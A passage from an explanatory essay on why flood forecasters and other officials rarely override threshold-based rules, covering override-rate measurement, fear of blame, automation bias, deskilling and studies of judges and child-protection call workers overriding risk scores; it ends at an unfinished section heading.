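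Delay can also hide an override. Suppose a flood forecast gives a probability of 55% at noon, above the 50% threshold for a warning, and the officer decides to wait for the midnight run. If that run gives 45%, she sends no warning, and a log that keeps only the latest forecast shows that she followed the rule, even though she held back for twelve hours after the forecast crossed the threshold. If the midnight run gives 70% and she then sends the warning, the log shows a threshold reached and a warning sent, even if people no longer have time to move their belongings.

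To detect such cases, a service has to record when the forecast first reached the threshold, when someone acted, and the latest time the action would still have been useful. It can then count a decision made after that time as a downward override. A shorter wait is only a delay, though the service should still report its length.

### Unofficial warnings in a Luxembourg municipality

Nobody keeps a log of some decisions. For *Warning cultures in practice*, Da Costa, Cloke and colleagues (2026) spent four and a half hours in March 2025 with ten local flood officials from a municipality that had flooded in 2021. The officials discussed past floods and worked through a scenario in which weather warnings and flood bulletins arrived over three imaginary days.

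The officials described what the study calls a "shadow system". They compared the national alerts with French and German weather sites, a rain radar, upstream river gauges and an independent local forecaster. They also used rules of thumb, such as the seven hours that water takes to arrive from one municipality upstream. Most no longer paid close attention to the official warnings, and one had deleted the LU-Alert app in annoyance. A yellow alert meant very little to them, they began to prepare at orange, and red usually came when the flood was already under way. One said the signal to act was a phone call from the mayor.

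A national log can show that an orange alert went out at noon, but not whether a particular municipality ignored it or had already put out sandbags at ten because of a reading from a gauge upstream.

Few of these habits are overrides in the strict sense. The officials complained that the national alerts came with no guidance on when to begin any particular measure, so an official who ignores a yellow alert is not breaking a rule. They came closest to an upward override when they said that, if conditions passed their own local thresholds, they would not hesitate to warn residents before the national services did.

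What people say they would do is weak evidence of how often they do it. In 2021 the officials waited, and they recalled that their local response was delayed because no decisive message had come by midday on 14 July. They may have become more willing to act since then, but the focus group can't confirm this because it covered only one municipality and included the mayor, whose office drew up the first list of participants. The study is good evidence that unofficial thresholds exist, but it does not measure how common they are or whether they work better than the official ones. Officials mostly don't write these thresholds down, so they would be difficult to test on past floods.

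### Dividing by the right number

Even a complete log can produce a misleading override rate. Suppose a service makes two forecasts a day for one river, or 730 a year. Ten of them reach the threshold, and staff decide not to act on three of those. They also act on two forecasts that stay below it. Dividing the five overrides by 730 gives 0.7%, close to the Polish figure, but staff overrode 30% of the forecasts that reached the threshold.

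The overall rate is so low because most of the other 720 forecasts were for ordinary days, when nobody would have considered a warning. If 20 of them came close to the threshold, including the two that staff overrode, the upward override rate among close cases was 10%.

A service should therefore report downward overrides as a share of crossings, and upward overrides as a share of forecasts just below the threshold. It has to define "just below" beforehand, for example as within 20 percentage points, because otherwise it can raise or lower the rate by moving the boundary. It should also count consecutive forecasts of the same flood as one case, so that staff who disagree with the rule through six forecasts of one flood are recorded as disagreeing once.

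### What rate to expect

Staff who feel free to use their judgement may still override rarely, because most of the rule's decisions are right. Suppose the rule makes 1,000 decisions and 50 are wrong, meaning that a well-informed person would have decided differently on the evidence available at the time. Acting on a 60% flood forecast isn't wrong just because no flood follows. Staff recognise and override 20 of the 50 errors. They also override 10 decisions that were right, so they override 3% of all decisions.

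| | Rule was right | Rule was wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff followed the rule | 940 | 30 | 970 |
| Staff overrode the rule | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Staff override 3% of decisions, and the number of wrong decisions falls from 50 to 40. Nobody has suppressed their judgement. Even staff who made no mistakes would override only 5% of decisions.

A rate below 1% is harder to interpret. At one service, the rule may be wrong in only five of 1,000 decisions, and staff override those five, a rate of 0.5%. At another, the rule is wrong in 50 of 1,000 decisions and staff disagree with it 30 times, as in the table, but they feel able to act on only six of those disagreements, a rate of 0.6%. If two-thirds of the six overrides are correct, the second service is left with 48 wrong decisions, eight more than if its staff had acted on every disagreement.

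The two services would look very different if staff also recorded the cases in which they disagreed with the rule but followed it. The first would have five disagreements and five overrides, and the second would have 30 disagreements and six overrides. This only works if people are willing to record their disagreements. Asking for their own decision before they see what the rule prescribes would help, because they would have less reason to match it.

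Small samples also make override rates hard to measure. If staff override 3% of crossings on average and each case is independent, there is a 54% chance of seeing no overrides in 20 crossings. It takes about 100 crossings for that chance to fall to 5%. A humanitarian framework that triggers once every three to five years would take 300 to 500 years to reach that number, so the only practical way to measure the rate is to combine records from many frameworks. The 146 activations in 2025 would be a large enough sample for one year, but they include only the cases where aid went ahead. Measuring the downward override rate also requires records of the cases where the forecast reached the trigger and someone stopped the money.

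## Why forecasters hold back

A duty officer who thinks the threshold is too high for a particular storm can be criticised whether she warns early or waits, but waiting is usually easier to defend. If the river floods, she can show that the forecast was below the threshold, whereas if she warns early and the river doesn't flood, people will ask why she ignored the procedure. Fear of blame is therefore an obvious explanation for rare overrides, and interviews with forecasters partly support it. But much of what looks like fear could instead be trust in the rule, a lack of authority or time, or a failure to notice that the rule is wrong.

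### The blame calculation

Let B1 be the blame for acting outside the rule when nothing happens, and B2 the blame for following the rule when disaster comes. If the probability of disaster is p, acting early brings an expected blame of (1 − p) × B1, and waiting brings p × B2. Someone who cares only about blame acts early if

p × B2 > (1 − p) × B1, or p > B1/(B1 + B2)

If B1 is four times B2, that threshold is 80%. The warehouse owner in the cost-loss example should act once the probability reaches 20%. At a forecast of 60%, waiting would cost her 60,000 on average, and acting would cost 20,000. An official who decided for her and cared only about blame would still wait, because 60% is below 80%.

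The same arithmetic explains why such an official might never override a rule. Suppose the rule prescribes action at 50%. She would act on her own initiative only above 80%, where the rule already requires action. If a disaster after she held back against the rule would bring her four times as much blame as a false alarm that the rule prescribed, she would hold back only below 20%, where the rule doesn't require action. With any threshold between 20% and 80%, she therefore follows the rule every time, as long as she believes the model's probability. She departs from it only if her own estimate is very different, for example if the model gives 45% and a call from upstream convinces her that the real chance is 85%.

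Most officials care about the flood as well as their careers. Suppose an official counts the blame for a false alarm (B1) as equivalent to a loss of 40,000 and the blame for a missed flood (B2) as equivalent to 10,000. If she adds these to the owner's costs, she acts when the probability of a flood is above 40%. That is much better than the 80% threshold she would use if she considered only her career, but it is still twice the 20% that the losses justify.

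Waiting for 80% also uses up the time when action would help most, because forecasts are usually least certain further ahead, as an article from the University of Reading points out.

Nobody has measured B1 and B2 for flood forecasters, so these figures only illustrate the logic. In *The Blame Game* (2010), the political scientist Christopher Hood argues more generally that people blame an official if they think a harm was avoidable and the official was responsible for it. Officials can respond by disputing what happened, arranging for someone else to be responsible, or choosing procedures that are easy to defend. A fixed threshold helps with the last two. The officer can say they followed the rule, and the people who wrote it can say the officer was responsible for applying it.

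The theory that officials act to avoid blame is hard to refute if it can explain every decision afterwards. An official may wait to avoid blame for a false alarm, or act early to avoid blame for a missed flood. To test the theory, a researcher has to say beforehand which mistake people will punish more, then check whether decisions change when the likely punishment changes.

### Flood forecasters in Europe and England

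The largest study of how forecasters use early flood alerts examined EFAS, then called the European Flood Alert System. *The European Flood Alert System and the communication, perception, and use* (Demeritt, Nobert and colleagues, 2013) drew on visits to 25 forecasting centres and interviews with 69 forecasters, civil protection officials and policy makers in 17 countries. Forecasters generally welcomed the alerts as a "pre-alert" that made them more watchful. But in most cases the alerts alone did not lead to further preparation or to earlier warnings for the public and the emergency services.

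Watching a river more closely is a sensible response to an uncertain forecast several days ahead, and it costs little. But the forecasters also had days to take other cheap precautions. The study attributes their hesitancy to wider institutional obstacles, which could include fear of blame, missing mandates, or plans that don't account for probabilities.

EFAS users worried that others would blame them for "wrong" alerts, according to Arnal and colleagues, who cite *Challenges in communicating and using ensembles in operational flood forecasting* (Demeritt, Nobert and colleagues, 2010). A national service that acts on an EFAS alert takes on the blame for errors in a model it doesn't run and can't correct. Its staff may prefer to wait until their own model agrees, even if the European forecast is good.

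The six English duty officers whom Arnal and colleagues interviewed in 2018 described similar worries. One warning officer said that "we get marked on messages that we send out" and that a warning based on a forecast would probably score low, because the flood doesn't always come. The Environment Agency does not formally score its officers, and the researchers treat the remark as a figure of speech. But the agency's database does score each warning by whether a flood followed, so an officer who believes the score reflects on her has a reason to wait, even if no manager looks at it.

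The same officer said that "we were always told to base it on what's happening", whereas other areas issued messages based on forecasts. Her caution could therefore come from her training as much as from fear of a low score, and one quotation isn't enough to tell which mattered more.

Another officer described the problem from the local authorities' side. Keeping staff on standby for a weekend is expensive, and a firm statement that it will flood lets an authority justify the spending. If the forecast gives only a probability, the authority has to judge for itself whether the spending is justified. He expected some authorities to resent this, because they would be "blamed for spending money if it doesn't happen" and blamed for spending too little if it does. A yes-or-no warning moves responsibility from the authority to the forecaster, which may be part of why authorities ask for one.

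The warning officers expected probabilistic forecasts to shift responsibility onto them, since "we're the last ones on the line". That could also make the role harder to staff. Duty officers volunteer for it on top of their ordinary jobs, and one warned that "people would walk away" if the pressure became too great. A service may reasonably keep a simple rule that leads to slightly worse decisions if the alternative is having no one on duty.

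English officers also feel pressure to warn too early. The agency's motto for incidents is "think big, act early, be visible". After the Boxing Day floods of 2015, some areas became "jumpy" about missing the next flood, and one officer described outside pressure to be seen to act, sometimes without the evidence. If a recent disaster makes the blame for a miss (B2) four times the blame for a false alarm (B1), the blame-minimising threshold falls from 80% to 20%. Fear of blame would then lead to early warnings and false alarms, so it holds forecasters back only where people punish a false alarm more than a miss.

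These interviews are good evidence of what officers worry about, but not of how often those worries change a decision. A colleague at the agency who helped develop the study chose the participants. Each officer spoke in front of the colleague they were paired with, so some may have been less frank than they would have been alone.

### Water managers who prefer not to be noticed

Blame is easier to see in a study of American water managers. *Weather Forecasts are for Wimps* (Rayner, Lach and Ingram, 2005) examines why water agencies made so little use of new seasonal climate forecasts, drawing on more than 120 interviews in southern California, the Pacific Northwest and the Washington DC area.

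The managers judged their success by how little attention they drew. Some said they knew they were doing well "when the customers aren't storming the building" or when the governor wasn't calling their boss. One utility had the legal right to return waste solids to the river at any time, but waited for high flows so that nobody would notice.

From the interviews, Rayner and colleagues derived a table of the consequences that managers seemed to expect:

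| | Established procedure | New method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good outcome | Business as usual | "Why bother?" |
| Bad outcome | "Soon forgotten" | "Heads will roll" |

A manager who succeeds with a new method gains almost nothing, while one who fails with it loses much more than a colleague who fails with the established method. Suppose the established method has a 10% chance of a bad outcome, and a bad outcome under the new method brings five times as much blame. The new method would reduce the manager's expected blame only if its chance of a bad outcome were below 2%. A method that halved the number of bad outcomes would therefore increase the manager's expected blame, even though it would be very valuable to the public.

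This table describes the adoption of a new forecasting method, so it applies only by analogy to an officer who overrides a threshold. The forecasts were also weak, with a slightly better than 50% chance of correctly predicting whether temperature and rainfall in a large region would be above, below or near average. A manager with fixed pipes and legal obligations to deliver water could reasonably find little use for such forecasts.

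But the managers had little knowledge to support their own explanation, that the forecasts were unreliable. Only one respondent had direct information about their accuracy. Several demanded at least 90% confidence but could give little basis for the figure when the interviewers asked. A 90% threshold would make sense if acting cost nine-tenths of the preventable loss, but nobody seems to have made that calculation.

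Some emergency managers in California told the researchers that they would need proof of accuracy before taking steps such as sandbagging buildings and plugging holes in manhole covers. Yet they had taken those same steps before the El Niño winter of 1997, when the public was worried. The demand for accuracy alone doesn't explain why they acted then. The blame calculation fits much better, because when everyone is talking about a storm, a manager will be criticized less for preparing if it misses and more for doing nothing if it hits. But this is rough evidence, and blame need not be the only reason, since political support may also have made money available.

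Managers felt safer using a technique that the US Army Corps of Engineers had approved, because they could cite the approval if they had to justify their actions to regulators, legislators or the public. Approval would not make the forecast more accurate, but it would lower B1 because using the forecast would become standard practice.

*Are forecasts still for wimps?* (2017) is a follow-up to *Weather Forecasts are for Wimps*, based on research at the same Pacific Northwest organisations about 15 years later. Forecasts three to five days ahead had become an ordinary part of water decisions, although most users still knew little about how they were made. Seasonal forecasts mostly served as background. People can evidently come to rely on a forecast they don't understand once it is part of their routine. But the forecasts and the monitoring had also improved, so it isn't clear how much of the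 change was due to routine.

### Whether following the rule protects people

Officials may follow the rule because they expect less blame after a disaster if they do. But the litigation over Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane in Australia, shows how hard it can be to say who followed the rule. The dam stored drinking water and held back floods. Under its operating manual, protecting the city took on more weight as the predicted lake level rose, and the flood engineers had to use the best available rainfall forecasts in that prediction. In January 2011, extreme rain raised the lake quickly, the engineers released very large amounts of water, and the river flooded thousands of homes and businesses.

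A commission of inquiry examined whether the engineers had followed the manual. In 2012 it referred three of them to Queensland's misconduct commission because it doubted their account of which strategy they had used and when. The misconduct commission cleared them later that year.

In November 2019, flood victims won a class action in the New South Wales Supreme Court. The judge found the engineers negligent, partly because they had relied on rain that had already fallen, although the manual required them to take account of forecasts. Two of the three defendants, the State of Queensland and the water company SunWater, settled for A$440 million. The dam's operator, Seqwater, appealed, and in September 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned the judgment against it.

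Waiting for rain to reach the ground before releasing water must have seemed cautious. An early release can cut off bridges and flood low-lying land, and it wastes drinking water if the storm turns away. But as the trial judge read it, the written manual differed from the engineers' usual practice, and others judged the engineers by the manual. Staff who hold back because "we always wait" may therefore have less protection than they think. Seqwater eventually won, but more than ten years after the flood.

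The case also exposes a gap in the blame calculation, which assumes no blame for someone who acts outside the rule before a disaster that comes anyway. In practice, an engineer who released water early against the manual, and whose city then flooded, would have to answer for the release. If B3 is the blame in that situation, the condition for acting early becomes

p > B1/(B1 + B2 − B3)

With B1 = 4, B2 = 1 and B3 = 0.5, the threshold rises from 80% to 89%. If B3 is as large as B2, the threshold reaches 100%, because the official gets no credit for having tried. This is a serious obstacle to actions that reduce a disaster without preventing it. After an evacuation, people can count who got out, but they can't see how much higher a river would have risen without an early release.

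The L'Aquila trial in Italy is a less direct comparison, because it involved no threshold. After months of small tremors around the city, a national commission of experts met there on 31 March 2009. Six days later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. In 2012, a court convicted six scientists and a civil protection official of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and reduced the official's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld that outcome in 2015.

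The prosecution argued that the experts had assessed the risk superficially and that residents had stayed indoors because of false reassurance. The official had said on television that the tremors were a favourable sign because they released energy, and the conviction that survived concerned what he told people rather than the absence of a warning. Many news reports nevertheless described the case as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do.

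A flood forecaster whose model gives a 45% chance of flooding, when the threshold for a warning is 50%, may have a good defence for issuing no warning, because she followed the rule. Her defence is much weaker if she tells a caller that there is no danger, because the rule doesn't cover a false description of the risk.

For forecasters who followed the news in 2012, though, the trial probably made staying silent look more dangerous. That would raise B2 and lower the threshold for a warning, so they would hold back less. Both court cases also followed disasters, so they provide almost no evidence about B1. An official who orders an unnecessary evacuation is more likely to face complaints, ridicule or a missed promotion than a court case.

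### Other explanations and what they predict

Several explanations fit low override rates about equally well. The explanations differ on what forecasters would do if nobody could trace a decision to them, and on what else would change their behaviour.

| Explanation | If decisions were anonymous | What else would change behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blame | More overrides | A recent disaster, a false alarm or public attention |
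| Justified trust | Little change | Evidence that the rule is wrong |
| No authority | Little change, but more objections to superiors | Formal permission to depart |
| Lack of time | Little change | Fewer cases or earlier forecasts |
| Misread probabilities | Little change | Different wording |
| Automation bias | Little change | Checking the other evidence first |
| Lost skill | Little change | Regular practice without the model |

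Several of these reasons can apply at once. An officer with two minutes to decide is more likely to trust the model's output, and one who has lost the skill to judge a river herself has good reason to trust it.

### Trust, authority and time

A forecaster who follows a rule because it is usually right isn't holding back. *How emergency managers (mis?)interpret forecasts*, by Wernstedt, Roberts and colleagues, cites research in which bias-corrected ensemble forecasts notably outperformed experienced human forecasters. That is a good reason to leave the model's probability unchanged, but not to act at 50% instead of 20%, because the right threshold also depends on costs and losses.

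Trust is only part of the explanation. *Feeling at risk matters* (2005) surveyed managers of community water systems in South Carolina and the Susquehanna River Basin of Pennsylvania. Those who found forecasts reliable were no more likely to use them than those who found them unreliable. Whether managers felt at risk from the weather mattered more. A service that improves its model after every missed flood may therefore not change how its users behave.

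The survey asked about using forecasts in general, not about overriding a threshold. If duty officers who record their own decision before seeing the rule's result nearly always agree with it, fear does little to explain why they rarely override it.

Some people follow a system's output because they lack the authority to override it. For example, some American dam operators must follow "rule curves", the Corps of Engineers' limits on how high the water may stand in reservoirs also used for flood control. An operator may be sure that the curve is wrong this week and still have no right to depart from it. Reassuring the operator about blame would not change this, though written permission to deviate might.

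Rayner and colleagues heard about such limits from nearly everyone. Water suppliers said that regulations kept them from using seasonal forecasts but that power generators surely could. The generators said their contracts prevented it and suggested emergency managers, who suggested farmers who irrigate. The irrigators saw the fewest limits and were already using seasonal forecasts in their planning. This supports the managers' account, since the people with the most freedom used the forecasts. But an irrigator who guesses wrong also answers to far fewer people than a city water supplier, so less fear of blame could produce the same pattern.

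A service can help distinguish the two explanations by permitting overrides without changing how it treats mistakes. If overrides increase, lack of authority was at least part of the problem. If they do not, staff may doubt that the permission will protect them after a false alarm, or they may agree with the rule. The municipal officials in Luxembourg whom Da Costa and colleagues interviewed have wide discretion, because the law requires municipalities to provide flood protection but does not say how. They readily set the national alert levels aside in favour of local knowledge.

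Time pressure is probably decisive in some workplaces, such as Polish job centres, where interviews last five minutes. But it can't explain why forecasters did little with EFAS alerts that arrived days ahead. An English duty officer is on call for a week at a time and has advance warning of most river floods, except in small, fast catchments. There, the officer might have half an hour to compare the forecast with the radar. A service that recorded how long each decision took could check whether overrides become rarer as that time gets shorter.

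### How the wording of a forecast affects the decision

Some people may hold back because they misread the forecast. Wernstedt and colleagues sent an online survey to 1,350 county emergency managers in the United States, and 231 replied. In one scenario, a seasonal forecast predicted a destructive flood in a community of 1,000 homes. Some managers read that 1 out of every 10 homes could suffer severe damage, and others read that there was a 0.1 probability that homes could. Two other groups read the same sentences with 9 out of 10 or 0.9 instead.

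More than 30% of the managers who read "1 out of every 10" called the loss not at all acceptable, compared with less than 15% of those who read "0.1 probability". Managers were randomly assigned to the versions, so differences in experience or fear of blame are unlikely to explain the gap. Each group had about 58 members, so the gap is roughly ten people.

Wernstedt and colleagues treat the two versions as numerically equivalent and the difference as a bias. But a careful reader could interpret them differently. "1 out of every 10 homes" suggests that a flood will damage about 100 homes, while a 0.1 probability "that homes could be severely damaged" can mean a 90% chance that nothing happens. The average loss might be the same, but someone could rationally find a certain loss of 100 homes less acceptable than a small chance of a larger loss.

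If one officer reads a forecast as a certainty and another reads it as a remote possibility, their service will make inconsistent decisions even if both are equally willing to act. A warning rule should specify exactly what event the probability refers to, for example "a 30% chance that the river exceeds 4.0 m at this gauge by Friday noon".

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it against other evidence. It can lead people to miss a problem because the system doesn't flag it, or to do something wrong because the system recommends it. An officer who sees "below threshold" on the screen and never looks at the gauge upstream is making the first kind of error. She doesn't override the system because it never occurs to her that she might need to.

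In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students flew a simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Half had a computerised aid that flagged problems and recommended responses. The aid was right most of the time, but the students knew that it could fail and that the gauges were always correct. When the aid failed to flag a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid facing the same events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students with the aid followed it about 65% of the time.

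Fear of blame is a poor explanation for these errors, because the students had no careers to protect and could see the evidence against the aid. But they were also beginners at an artificial task. An experienced river forecaster has a sense of how the river should behave, which may make a strange forecast easier to notice.

Experience and training do not seem to remove the problem. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. One group received correct advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.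 Average diagnostic scores were about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second.

If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases must have been about 23 points lower with bad advice than with good advice. Some of that gap exists because good advice helped the first group, but the trial had no group of doctors working alone, so that share can't be measured. The result still shows that trained professionals often failed to correct errors that the researchers considered clinically significant. Because the errors were deliberate, a more accurate model would not change this finding. Such a model would give doctors fewer errors to catch, but it might also give them less reason to look for them.

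Another experiment separates automation bias from blame more clearly. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka and colleagues told some participants that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer errors with the automated aid than those who were not accountable for either. Having to justify themselves can therefore make people check the machine more carefully.

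The effect of accountability on forecasters depends on what they must answer for. Forecasters who must answer for accuracy have a reason to check every output, but if they must answer only for departures from the rule, the safest course is to accept every output. A service creates this second kind of accountability when it requires a written explanation for each override but none for following the rule. Reviewing a sample of all decisions, including those in which a forecaster followed the rule and was wrong, could reduce both fear of blame and automation bias.

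Hydrologists have little evidence of their own on this question. Pagano and colleagues note that hydrologists had said almost nothing about automation and expertise, while meteorologists had debated the subject openly for decades. Drawing on that debate and on psychology, they conclude that automation can change people's behaviour for the worse, and that people may misjudge the quality of automated guidance. People may overrate the guidance, or they may underrate it, as when an officer who remembers one spectacular failure trusts a good model too little.

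### Skill lost through disuse

An officer who rarely overrides the model may lose the ability to recognise when she should. In 1977 the American meteorologist Leonard Snellman warned of "meteorological cancer", his term for forecasters passing on computer guidance and gradually ceasing to use their own judgement. The worry is especially plausible in river forecasting, where much of the knowledge is local. Rayner and colleagues found that new staff at water agencies commonly took three to ten years to learn the peculiarities of a system. A new officer who relies on the model during those years may never learn those peculiarities.

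Some of the best recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres in Poland that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. It includes only examinations that doctors carried out without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

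A fall of that size is unlikely to be chance, but other things may have changed at the same time. For example, the later patients may have had fewer growths, or the doctors may have had less time for each examination. The study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted the software. Three months is also a very short time to lose a skill, and the doctors may instead have become less attentive when the software was off. That would also be bad for patients, but it would be easier to reverse.

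In flood forecasting, a loss of skill would be hardest to notice where floods are rare. A doctor may perform hundreds of examinations a year, but an officer on a river that reaches its danger level about once every five years will see only about six relevant floods in a thirty-year career. She needs to practise on past or simulated floods whether or not the system is automated. A service could test officers every year on archived cases, without the model's output, and compare their accuracy over time. A steady decline would point to lost skill. If officers judge the archived cases well but never depart from the rule on duty, lost skill does not explain why they follow it.

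The same archive could be used to test directly whether fear of blame stops officers from overriding the rule. Officers would all decide on the same past forecasts, including some where the rule was wrong on the evidence available at the time. One group would answer anonymously, a second would know a manager will review every departure from the rule, and a third would know a manager will review the accuracy of all their decisions. If fear of blame is important, the second group should override least. If automation bias is the main problem, the third group should catch the most errors, and the anonymous group should do no better than the second. Each group would need about 200 decisions, or ten from each of twenty officers, to detect a difference between override rates of 10% and 20%. It would need more if some officers override much more readily than others.

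## When overriding improves the decision

Overriding a threshold can prevent a loss that the rule would have allowed, or it can discard a good recommendation, so officers who override more often won't necessarily make better decisions. How often overrides must be right to improve decisions depends on whether they start an action or stop one.

### The break-even rates

The warehouse owner can spend 20,000 to prevent a loss of 100,000. If she overrides the rule upward and a flood comes, she is 80,000 better off than if she had followed it. If no flood comes, she has wasted 20,000. The gain from one flood covers four false alarms, so her upward overrides save money if floods follow more than one in five of them.

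A downward override saves 20,000 if no flood comes and costs 80,000 if one does, so she has to be right more than four times in five. In general, the break-even rate is C/L for upward overrides and 1 − C/L for downward ones, which is the cost-loss rule applied to the override instead of the forecast. The asymmetry reverses for expensive actions. If protection cost 70,000, upward overrides would have to be right more than 70% of the time, and downward overrides only more than 30%.

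A good officer can therefore have a low success rate. Suppose one officer makes 100 upward overrides for owners like this one, and floods follow 25 of them. She has raised 75 false alarms but saved the owners 500,000. A colleague who makes 100 downward overrides and is right 75 times has a much higher success rate, but he has cost the owners 500,000.

Overrides can be profitable even without good judgement, because the threshold may be wrong. If the threshold is 50% when it should be 20%, the owner would gain on average from acting on 35% forecasts, even if she chose which ones to act on by tossing a coin. Lowering the threshold to 20% would be better, because she would then act on all of them.

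Once the threshold is at 20% and the probabilities are calibrated, deciding at random loses money compared with following the rule. Acting on a 10% forecast costs 10,000 more on average than not acting, and not acting on a 40% forecast costs 20,000 more than acting. An officer can then do better than the rule only if she knows something about the case that the forecast doesn't reflect.

### The case against discretion

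In a 1954 book, the American psychologist Paul Meehl questioned whether experts could predict better than a formula. He compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts in her head, with mechanical prediction, in which a formula combines them.

Many psychologists at the time doubted that group statistics could settle anything about one person. Gordon Allport, whom Meehl quotes, objected that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so. A flood officer who says that this storm is different makes much the same point. She may be right, but she has to be able to tell which storms are different. Otherwise, she is using a judgement nobody has tested in place of a rule with a known error rate.

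Meehl compared experts with formulas by counting which were right more often. In 1996, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found that mechanical prediction was almost always at least as good as clinical judgment. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a later meta-analysis of studies on health and behaviour by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the experts were substantially more accurate in only 6% to 16%.

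In the remaining studies there was little difference, but that is still a reason to use the formula. It is usually cheaper, and it gives the same answer to the same facts every time, while a person may weigh them differently from one day to the next.

This evidence mostly concerns experts working without the formula, whereas an officer who overrides a rule has usually seen its recommendation. Someone who is worse than the formula overall could still improve on it by correcting a few of its errors. Suppose the formula is wrong in 20 cases out of 100, and the expert alone would be wrong in 25. If she corrects five of the formula's errors and otherwise accepts its answers, only 15 errors remain. To find out whether people do this in practice, researchers need to study experts who can see the recommendation and are free to override it.

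### Bail judges who overrode a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who decided whether defendants would wait for trial at home or in jail. A tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a court date and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone with a new-arrest score of 6, so the step from 5 to 6 was a decision threshold.

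The judges could override the tool for any reason, and did so in 18% of 37,855 cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

A judge may override the tool because she is more lenient than its designers, or because she thinks it is wrong about a particular person. Angelova and colleagues separated these motives by holding the release rate fixed. If a judge released 80% of her defendants, they compared the misconduct rate among those she released with the rate that would have resulted from releasing the 80% with the lowest scores. The two rates would be the same if the judge agreed with the tool's ranking and only preferred a different cut-off.

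On average, the misconduct rate under the judges' decisions was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the tool's, an increase of 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. About 90% did worse than the tool, and the other 10% did better.

This is strong evidence for Meehl's view, although the judges had few chances to learn anything new. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant, and the hearing itself usually lasted less than five minutes. A flood officer who can telephone someone on the riverbank is more likely to learn something missing from the model's data. The study also measures accuracy only against the legal goal of avoiding misconduct. A judge who released some riskier defendants because they had small children at home would count as less accurate, even if she had predicted their behaviour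 perfectly. However, the results were similar across race, age, education and seriousness of the charge.

Restricting overrides to the best 10% of judges would be difficult because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them reliably, even with an average of about 610 cases each. It would be much harder for a flood service, whose officers may each see only a few close cases a year. Seniority and low override rates would not help identify the better judges, who had about as many years of experience as the others and overrode about as often. The one notable difference in background was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

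Research in other fields also gives mixed results. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which hiring managers who overrode recommendations more often hired worse employees. In another study they cite, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because doctors know when a guideline doesn't fit.

### A fault in a child-protection score

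Meehl himself allowed for overriding a formula when you know a decisive fact that it leaves out. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and you then learn that he has just broken his leg. You would ignore the formula, however good its record, because it doesn't account for broken legs. For a flood forecaster, the equivalent might be a fallen tree blocking a culvert.

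A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created an unusual test of how people respond when a score leaves out something important. Call workers at the county's child-protection hotline decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from official records. If a child's risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, the tool labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen incorrect scores in some cases.

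De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers investigated 66% of all the cases that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. Because the 66% includes the mistakes, the gap between correctly and mistakenly labelled cases must have been wider than nine percentage points. Workers therefore resisted the mistaken labels to some extent, but still followed most of them.

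The workers were better at adding an investigation when the displayed score was too low than at leaving one out when it was too high. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, compared with about 30% of the others. Scores that were too high made much less difference to whether they investigated, except near the top of the scale.

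The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Among investigated cases in the same range of displayed scores, more than half of those with an underestimated score led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. The social workers who decided on services after a visit may have relied on some of the same records as the call workers, so their decisions are not a fully independent check.

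The call workers could have done this without noticing the fault, because someone who weighs the score alongside the call and the family's records will follow a wrong score less often than a correct one. But De-Arteaga and colleagues measured mistakes against the score that the tool should have shown, so we can't tell from their main comparison whether the workers could improve on a correct score.

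Allowing staff to override therefore protects against bad inputs, but it also means they will discard some good recommendations. Suppose that staff discretion costs an average of 1,000 per case when the inputs are correct and saves 50,000 per case when they are badly wrong. Discretion then pays for itself if the inputs are badly wrong in more than about 2% of cases. Such errors might be rarer than that at a service with reliable gauges and automatic data checks, but might not be at one with a newly installed model.

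Despite the fault, the county also made better choices with the tool than before. Workers still investigated about 45% of cases, but the share of investigations that led neither to services nor to a link with an existing case fell from 63% to 56%. This comparison over time had no control group, so other changes at the county could have contributed.

### Which changes to sales forecasts helped

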